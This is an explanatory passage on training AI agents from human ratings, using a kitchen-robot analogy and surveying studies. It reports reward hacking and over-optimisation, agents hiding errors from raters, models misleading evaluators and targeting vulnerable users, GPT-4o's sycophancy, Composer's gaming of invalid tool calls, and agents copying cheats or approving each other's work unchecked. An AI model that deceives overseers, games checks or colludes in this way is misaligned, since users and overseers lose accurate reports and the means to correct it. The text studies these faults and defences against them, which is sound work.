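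The method asks each person which of two recorded episodes is better on each value and which is better overall. From the answers about single values, it learns one reward per value, shared by everyone. It then sorts people into clusters. It repeatedly assigns each person to the cluster whose weights on the values best predict that person's overall choices, then adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the new clusters. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each cluster and asks for new comparisons of the behaviour that training produces.

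The researchers tested it with simulated people and a single learner, in two small simulated worlds. In one, a firefighter balances following professional practice against saving lives by any means. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination, keeping pedestrians safe and giving a comfortable ride. They ran each test ten times and compared the method with an earlier one that also asks questions during training and with a version that uses only a fixed batch of comparisons.

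| | Firefighter | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall choices predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| The same, earlier method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The same, fixed batch only | 91.5% | 77.1% |

A few clusters were enough to predict most people's choices, even with 14 value systems. The fixed-batch version predicted 91.5 percent of choices in the firefighter task, yet the policies trained on its rewards were useless. This further supports asking for feedback as behaviour changes.

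These raters were easier to model than real ones. Each followed a fixed set of weights exactly, and they all agreed on what each value meant. Real diners might disagree about whether "careful" means not spilling or not bumping into chairs. Each simulated firefighter rater also answered 300 questions before being asked any during training. In some runs, two clusters with different weights ended up with the same policy, so distinguishing them made no practical difference.

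Clustering also doesn't resolve the original conflict when people have to share the result. The runner could hurry to the tables of people who want speed and slow down for the others. But the tables share an aisle, and a runner that hurries past may spill soup on somebody who asked for care, so someone still has to decide how fast it may go there.

### One trade-off for the team

If the owner decides on, say, 40 percent speed and 60 percent care, giving both robots those weights may not be the best way for them to carry out the decision together. The team might do better if the cook concentrated on speed and the runner on care.

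In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) keep the team's trade-off fixed and let each agent learn its own emphasis. Their method first estimates what each agent contributed to each objective by comparing the team's value under the agent's actual action with the average over the actions it might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. This is close to a difference reward, calculated separately for speed and care.

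Suppose hurrying round a corner gives the runner an advantage of +0.5 on speed and -0.3 on care. With the team's weights of 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for care, the total is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.02, so training slightly encourages the action. If the runner's own weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the total is -0.14, and training discourages it. After updating the policies, the software runs the team again and scores the result with the team's weights. It then shifts the runner's weights in the direction that would have raised that score. In a more flexible version, an agent's weights can change from moment to moment.

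The experiments used two or three simulated agents in four tasks, such as spreading out to cover landmarks, with saving energy as the second objective. There were no human raters. The main measure, hypervolume, is larger when a method's policies offer better results across many trade-offs. The flexible version had the highest average in every task, but it beat a version without individual emphases by only 0.4 to 1.6 percent. In the task with the smallest gain, the difference was well within the variation between runs. The version without individual emphases already far outperformed agents that learned independently, so most of the improvement over independent learning came from other parts of the method, including the separate credit for each objective.

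This method alone would give the six raters and the four raters little help. The emphases belong to the robots, and the team's 40 and 60 percent have to come from another source.

### Raters who misreport

Raters can exaggerate in rankings as well as on a slider. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a weakness voting theorists have long known. In the example with the detour, the six can get fast service by falsely ranking careful handling last. The four can respond by falsely ranking the detour first, because they prefer it to fast service.

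| Who misreports | Fast | Careful | Detour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 14 | 4 | Careful |
| The six | 12 | 8 | 10 | Fast |
| The six and the four | 12 | 4 | 14 | Detour |

When both groups misreport, the detour wins, even though all ten raters actually consider it worse than careful handling. Any three of the group of six can start this, because they can make fast service win if everyone else is honest. The incentive to misreport follows mathematically from the rule, but Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test how often paid annotators or ordinary users act on it.

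A strategic rater still wants good service of some kind, but a rater acting in bad faith may want the robots to fail or may find it funny when they do. The corruption bounds for several learners cover this case, but the damage they allow for grows with the share of bad data. That share is hard to control on an open platform, where one person can hold several accounts.

Ignoring raters who keep disagreeing with everyone else would remove honest raters whose values are in the minority. Clips with known answers are a better test if they ask about facts, such as which of two dishes was full, because the answers don't depend on a rater's values. Someone who keeps getting these wrong is careless or dishonest. A saboteur can still pass the test and lie only about the clips that matter, so the designer should also limit how much any one person can change the result.

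### Cobot and its 254 trainers

The chat program Cobot provides an unusually long record of many real people training one agent live. Cobot operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users moved through the rooms of a mansion and talked. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people.

Cobot was already popular before it learned from feedback. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it recorded who talked to whom and answered questions about it. When the researchers introduced this feature, the share of activity in the room directed at Cobot rose from about 3 events in 1,000 to more than 50. Users began competing for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates, and some of the social effects were severe enough that the researchers had to add controls. The competition shows how readily people will work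 to change a number they can see, although these users weren't trying to steer Cobot's training.

In May 2000 the researchers let Cobot start conversations as well. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot chose every few minutes from nine actions, including introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room, starting a word game called a roll call, and staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and hugging or spanking it counted as weaker feedback. The software credited all feedback to the most recent of the nine actions, so a user who was pleased with one of Cobot's answers sometimes rewarded an unrelated roll call.

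Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. That is about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, whom the researchers call M, gave feedback 594 times, almost a fifth of the total.

Pooling all this feedback would have let M's tastes dominate. The researchers expected a few people to do most of the training, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone. It then acted on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room. M loved roll calls, and the policy learned for M chose them 99 percent of the time. Another user, S, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and S's policy chose those 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent under random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their tastes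 when they came in and back when they left.

The average reward fell over the months, and M and S gave less feedback of both kinds even as Cobot learned what they liked. A falling average therefore didn't reliably show that the agent was getting worse, although it would in most reinforcement learning experiments. The researchers concluded that satisfied users stop giving feedback, and that others probably grew bored with tricks they had once enjoyed. They judged success instead by whether each policy matched the pattern of that user's rewards. That is more sensible, but it doesn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether the Living Room was a better place to talk.

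Learning a separate policy for each person also takes more feedback than most people will give. For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to random choice, so the mixture still leaned towards the few who had given a lot of feedback. Suppose M is in the room with four users whose policies are near random, and Cobot gives all five policies equal weight. Cobot then starts a roll call about 38 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent without M, and the other four must either accept this or type punishments.

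## Agents that learn to please the rater

Cobot learned to start roll calls because M rewarded them. The purpose of the training was M's enjoyment, so learning this behavior counted as success. In the kitchen, the supervisor's approval is only a means of getting hot food to the right tables, but a runner can learn to earn it without delivering the food.

### How a small error takes over a policy

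The problem starts when the supervisor rates the delivery of an empty dish above that of a full one. The supervisor can't see into a covered dish, and the runner carries an empty one faster because it is lighter, so the runner gets +0.9 instead of +0.7. This error does no harm as long as the runner never picks up an empty dish.

Learning agents vary their actions to find better ones, though, and the same search turns up behaviour that the supervisor overrates. Let the runner pick up an empty dish by accident on 2 percent of its trips. Under the COACH rule with a step size of 0.3, each trip raises the log odds of taking an empty dish by an average of

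0.3 × p × (1 − p) × 0.2

where p is the current chance of taking one and 0.2 is the difference between the two ratings. The increase is tiny at first, because the runner rarely does the thing that earns the extra praise. It takes about 440 trips for p to rise from 2 to 4 percent, but only 230 more to reach 8 percent and 130 more to reach 16. After about 950 trips, half the dishes are empty, and the supervisor's average rating has risen from 0.70 to 0.80.

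The runner doesn't need to know that the dish is empty or that it is fooling anyone. The slow start also makes the fault easy to miss. When 4 percent of the dishes are empty, a check of 20 random dishes has a 44 percent chance of missing them all.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model has its own errors, and an agent can train against it for far longer than a person could give feedback with a slider. Over-optimisation occurs when more training raises the model's score but lowers true quality.

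Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. They needed to know the true quality of the answers at many points during training, and asking people each time would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a single language model against one of the smaller models.

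One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence. It takes the log of how many times likelier an answer is under the new policy than under the old one, and averages this over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

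d(a − b × d)

measured from the quality of the starting policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. (These round numbers show only the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 by selection would take about 200 billion answers.) The researchers chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on selections from up to 60,000, where it still fitted well.

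With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b × log d), which declines more gently and returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance of the peak rather than twice. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may be too short or too long for another.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. It rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise follows some other distribution or another kind of error is involved. The empty dish would be another kind of error, because its extra 0.2 is the same on every trip.

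Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same decline, with GPT-4 judging quality, even in some newer methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

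The other change concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple argument. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, and it gives no information about the quality of any other answer. The most that training can do with such data is pick the best of those 2M. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and all the comparisons are relevant to the task, the gain over the starting policy is at most

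σ√(2 log(1 + 2M))

Limiting the KL divergence to K also caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower of the two caps applies. With σ = 1, the cap set by the number of comparisons is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40 percent.

This suggests setting the limit K at about the natural log of the number of relevant comparisons, which is 7 for a thousand and 14 for a million. A lower K wastes data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. The bound levels off instead of falling, so it gives the most a dataset can support but not how much quality a policy loses by going further. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. These experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and all the answers came from one language model.

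### Raters who see only part of the scene

In these experiments, the simulated rater saw every answer in full, but a supervisor in a busy kitchen can't see everything the robots do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a person rates what they can see and has to guess the rest. One of their examples is a software assistant that can hide its error messages, much as a kitchen robot could hide a broken plate.

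When the runner drops a plate, it can leave the pieces in view or push them under the counter. Leaving them is worth -1, because someone has to sweep them up, and the supervisor rates it -1. Hiding them is worth -2, because someone may cut a hand on them later. But a supervisor who sees a clean floor can't tell whether a plate broke. If they believe the pieces are under the counter with probability p, they rate a clean floor -2p on average, so hiding the pieces gets the better rating whenever p is below 0.5. If plates break on one trip in fifty, any sensible supervisor would put p well below that.

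Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy would because the person overestimates it more. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Suppose putting away a stack of clean plates is worth 3, but showing them to the supervisor first reduces this to 2. If the supervisor sees nothing, they believe with probability q that the runner did the job, so they rate the evening at 3q. The runner then gets a better rating by showing the plates whenever q is below two-thirds.

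Their main theorem is that training on such ratings produces at least one of these faults whenever it leads to a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better. The reason is short. On average,

rating = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If one policy has a higher rating than another but a lower true value, the rater must overestimate the first policy more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that training uses unlimited comparisons.

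Telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see helps in some cases. In four small computer tests with a simulated rater and one agent, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it three times. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Some problems remain even with a perfect description of what the rater saw. Suppose the supervisor rates a clean floor -0.2, and the software knows that p, the chance that a clean floor hides a broken plate, is 0.1. The rating fits values of 0 for an unbroken plate and -2 for a hidden broken one. It fits values of -1 and +7 equally well, and a runner trained on those would break plates to hide them. More ratings of clean floors can't show which pair is right, but looking under the counter on some evenings can. Lang and colleagues suggest a similar mixture of partial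 views, which are easy to get, and full views, which take more effort.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Raters can also make mistakes when they can see all the relevant information, because checking takes time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, each using an automatic reward meant to resemble human judgement. People then rated answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

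For the questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers tried two rewards for the questions, one from ratings of answers to that kind of question and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

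| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

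Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters spent the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most raters got worse at judging, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its answers became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training itself.

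The reward for programs deliberately checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests themselves. Its correlation with people's judgements was still 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements. The models were small, and people supplied ratings in batches, never while a model was learning. A kitchen supervisor has about two seconds per judgement, so they are unlikely to do better than these raters did in three minutes.

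Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a simpler way to win approval. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that agreed with them, sounded confident or ran long. The supervisor may see clearly where the fish goes but wrongly believe that it is for table four. A runner that takes it there then gets +0.7, and one that takes it to the right table gets -0.6.

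### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually don't talk with the model, so it has little information for tailoring its answers to each of them, but users reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when its training rewards a thumbs-up from the user, with language models playing the users. They trained a single chatbot in rounds, in which it learned from one batch of conversations and then produced the next.

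In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users described harmful habits and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged those habits. The starting model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

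Most people probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addictions, so the researchers repeated the second task with only 2 percent of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their addictions, while giving the other 98 percent sensible advice.

A restaurant chain could have the same problem if one supervisor in fifty never lifts the lid to check a dish. A runner that could tell supervisors apart might bring empty dishes only on that person's shifts. Even if all of those dishes were empty, the chain's share of full dishes would fall by only 2 percentage points. A random check of 200 dishes would include only about four from those shifts, so the check should cover enough dishes to report results for each supervisor separately.

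Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. The other remedy used a second language model to remove bad conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

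Because the users were simulated, these results are weaker evidence of how common the problem would be in practice. For some of the tasks, the researchers describe the users' behaviour as unrealistic. The results do show that an agent can behave well towards almost everyone and badly towards a few, and that an average score will hide this.

### Products that learned from their users

Three companies have published accounts of training widely used systems on their users' reactions. Each account describes one model learning from a great many people, and all the figures are the companies' own.

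OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations.

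OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The company gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The user test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. If training on approval had made the model more flattering, it would probably do well on a test of approval. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user tests are positive.

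OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that affected 2 percent of them would reach 10 million people.

Meta trained a model on "Love" reactions, which users give to a small share of its replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward model's predicted rate of these reactions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate across ten past updates. With so few updates, the plausible range is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The reactions were also associated with users staying longer with the product. The correlation shows that Meta could predict what users would love, which is different from predicting what would help them. The paper acknowledges this, warns that the reward model mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends using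 it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Of the three systems, Cursor's is the closest to continuous feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on people's responses to its work. Cursor collects these responses, adjusts the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. People then respond to the new version, so the feedback nearly always concerns the current policy.

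Users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits than they did with an earlier version, and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Response time fell by 10.3 percent. These improvements are modest, and the post doesn't give margins of error. Keeping an edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, since people have to work with the code afterward, but it isn't fully independent of the training signal, which comes from the same kind of behaviour.

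Composer also learned two ways to cheat. It calls tools to do things like read files, and the training software threw away any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the bad score. A runner could do much the same by blocking the camera before a difficult delivery. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

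Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users give the feedback than in a simulated test, and that engineers can learn from each attempt what to fix. This argument is persuasive for code that fails to run or work that never gets done, but less so for the faults Wen and colleagues found, because users can't complain about a mistake they haven't noticed.

### Judging after the consequences

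One defence is to ask for the rating after the result is known. A shopper who needs an 8K television will be pleased with a chatbot that says the cheap one is 8K, until they switch it on and find that it isn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate the purchase and its result before they asked for a rating, a method they call hindsight simulation. The simulated result must not depend on the chatbot's claims, so that the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

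During training, another language model played the shopper and rated the conversations. Training ran in batches, with one chatbot learning at a time. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while shoppers' actual results got worse. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and results improved.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet, chose what to ask, read the model's prepared replies and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service once before learning whether the item met their requirement and once after. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

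| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The actual benefit was -1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for getting a suitable item at the lowest price. On average, then, people advised by the first model would have been better off buying nothing. Yet a developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the worse model.

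This is the best evidence here for any defence, because people tested the result and the study measured what happened to them. But the case was convenient, because the researchers had written the product list and so knew whether each television was suitable, and the outcome was available immediately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long-term consequences.

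For most deliveries, the supervisor can wait to rate the runner until the lid comes off at the table, so the kitchen doesn't need a simulation. Waiting removes the advantage of an empty dish, but it also delays the rating. If the lid comes off a minute after the runner picks up the dish, the runner has made 120 decisions by then, and none of the usual windows for reaction time would reach back that far. The software would have to record which delivery each rating is about. Some consequences take even longer to appear, such as a cut hand the next morning.

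### Limiting how far a policy can move

Another defence is to keep the trained policy close to its starting point, either by setting a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the two or by subtracting a penalty for distance from the reward. The runner began by taking an empty dish on 2 percent of its trips. Raising that share to 98 percent would require a KL divergence of about 3.7, while a limit of 0.1 would hold it to about 11 percent.

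That offers protection, but the limit restricts good changes just as much. If the runner waits for the cook's bell on 2 percent of its trips and should wait on 98 percent, this improvement also needs a distance of 3.7, so the limit would stop it at 11 percent too. The method therefore works best when the starting policy is already good and needs only small adjustments.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for distance made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve its answers at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a designer who can measure true quality might do as well by stopping training at the right time. A designer who cannot measure it still has to guess the size of the penalty. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a starting point, but it comes from choosing among written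 answers, so applying it to a robot that makes two decisions a second would be speculative.

With several robots, the limits also add up, so a limit that seems cautious for each robot may allow the team to change a great deal. If eight robots choose their actions independently and each stays within 0.1, their joint policy can move by 0.8.

A related approach is to reward an agent for behaving like people, rather than like its earlier self. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2026) studied a program that accompanies a live melody with chords. When rewarded only for harmony, the program repeated safe, trivial chords and scored well. The researchers added a reward for playing that a second network could not tell apart from human playing. The original reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody,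 not a listener's approval, so this is only indirect evidence about pleasing raters. The approach also needs recordings of people doing the job well. A restaurant might have these for carrying dishes but not for coordinating two robots.

### Deciding when to stop

Neither a later judgement nor a distance limit can guarantee that approval will keep tracking results. Random checks of deliveries can catch mistakes that raters share, and they also show when approval stops tracking results. The designer needs to write a stopping rule in advance, because rising approval makes it tempting to continue training, as it did at OpenAI.

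Suppose 80 percent of dishes normally arrive full and at the right table, and someone checks 400 random deliveries a week. The measured percentage will typically vary by about 2 points by chance. The designer has to decide how large a drop in it should stop the training while the ratings are still rising.

| Stop if the share of correct dishes falls below | Chance of a false alarm over 20 weeks | Chance of catching a true fall to 70% in one week |
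|---|---|---|
| 76% | 37% | Over 99% |
| 74% | 3% | 96% |

The stricter threshold of 74 percent is better because it detects serious problems almost as well and causes far fewer false alarms. It is slow to catch small problems. If the true share fell only to 76 percent, the rule would stop training in about one week out of six. Checking only 100 deliveries a week would double the random error in the measured share, so the designer would have to accept more false alarms or miss larger declines.

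When the rule stops the training, the designer should go back to an earlier saved policy. It is reasonable to choose the one with the best weekly result, but that result will overstate how good the policy is. If 20 saved policies were all equally good, the one with the best result would appear about 3.7 points better than it was. A new check of the chosen policy removes this bias.

The dish count should also stay out of the training reward. If the robots earn points for each dish that the checker records as full and correctly delivered, they may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, for example by delivering a full dish of the wrong soup. Using the count only to stop training or choose between saved versions makes this much less likely. The person counting should also look under the counter occasionally for broken plates, which the count doesn't include.

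## Reward hacking between agents

A runner robot can learn on its own that empty dishes earn better ratings. Other robots in the kitchen can make the problem worse. A second runner can copy the trick, the cook and the runner can hide each other's mistakes, and two runners competing for approval can push each other to use the trick.

Researchers have observed language-model agents copying each other, and pairs of agents approving each other's work without checking it. The claim that learning agents make each other worse by competing is still supported mostly by argument. None of these studies had people rate the agents while the agents were learning.

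### Copying a shortcut

Suppose the restaurant buys a second runner, and both runners can read a log of past deliveries and their ratings. The log shows higher ratings for the first runner's empty dishes than for its full ones. The first runner started with 2 percent empty dishes and took about 950 trips to reach half. If the log leads the new runner to start at 10 percent, it needs only about 220, because it skips the slow start. (Two runners that share one policy don't even need a log.)

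Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested copying among language models that write code. All 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each one before running it. Every agent got a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

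In most experiments the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted code that passed by cheating and rejected honest code that failed.

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% | 7% working alone |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
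| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case | 34% | No comparison group |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% of the other agents |

The study covers six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about 80 percent of the total.

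The 33 percent of agents that cheated before seeing anyone else's work did so largely because their instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough to get code accepted. When Vaid gave that line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

The 94 percent comes from teams whose members had produced the cheats themselves, so it may partly reflect some problems leading to more cheating than others. Planting one accepted cheat in the record had a similar effect, raising cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

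An accepted cheat might spread because it looks permitted or because it provides a method that works. The results suggest that both matter. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, but most agents still copied the cheat.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw one of them also cheated. This test had no comparison group that saw no cheat, so it is unclear how much of the cheating came from exposure. Elsewhere in the study, agents with an empty record cheated from almost never to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions.

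The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent could still read the earlier conversation. When new agents had only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent without the exposure.

In the network experiment, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread from a planted agent.

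These agents copied what they read, which shows that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves once it sees other agents' approved work. The study does not show what training on human feedback would do, because the agents' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed and the signal came from an automated check rather than a person's judgement.

### When a copied trick spreads or dies out

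*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examines a trick that small coding models learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the models against an automated test that the models' own code could interfere with, for instance by changing how failures were reported. They then showed code from two of the trained models to 14 other models that were not being trained. After seeing ten examples from one of the two trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error report, it then used the trick in 25 percent of cases.

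Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare trick spreads through a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's successes. Suppose a new runner studies five deliveries that earned high ratings, and a small share x of all such deliveries were empty. The chance that one of its five examples is empty is about 5x. Let the runner copy an empty example on 10 percent of its attempts, and let it succeed honestly on 80 percent of attempts when it has seen no trick. Empty dishes then make up about

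5x × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.63x

of its own highly rated deliveries, so the trick dies out along the chain. If the work is harder and honest attempts succeed only 40 percent of the time, the result is 1.25x and the trick spreads. In general, with k examples, a copying probability θ and an honest success rate u, a rare trick spreads when kθ/u is greater than 1. The formula assumes that no agent invents the trick for itself, which a learning robot might.

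A trick can also become more common without other agents copying it, if the agent that uses it gets more of the work. Hu and colleagues had language models assign coding tasks to one of four agents, and several of the models chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it. A kitchen that gives more deliveries to its highest-rated runner would spread a trick that raises ratings in the same way.

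### Covering another agent's fault

Suppose the cook leaves the fish out of the soup, and the runner notices. If the runner reports it, the supervisor moves the slider to -0.6, and both robots receive that rating. If the runner puts the lid on and sets off, both get +0.7. The shared rating can therefore teach the runner to hide the cook's mistake, even if the runner has no loyalty to the cook.

Researchers have observed agents that stop looking for faults, but nobody in these studies observed trained robots hiding a fault they had noticed. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game devised by Shi and colleagues, in which two language-model agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a task and then judges the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after receiving the other's complete work log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but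 the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule requires them to reject everything.

After each verdict, the agents learn whether the work was correct, which it was 87 percent of the time. An agent that follows the rule therefore repeatedly learns that its rejection was wrong. A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 on average and rejecting earns 1.3. In the notes they write to themselves after each episode, the agents gradually convince themselves not to follow the rule. With an untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in 65 percent of episodes.

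A penalty for approving bad work seems the obvious solution, but it has to be large. Let a correct verdict earn +1, a wrong rejection -1, and a wrong acceptance -(1 + λ). If the work is correct with probability p, blind acceptance pays better unless λ is at least

(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

This is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95, so a better cook gives the runner a stronger reason not to check.

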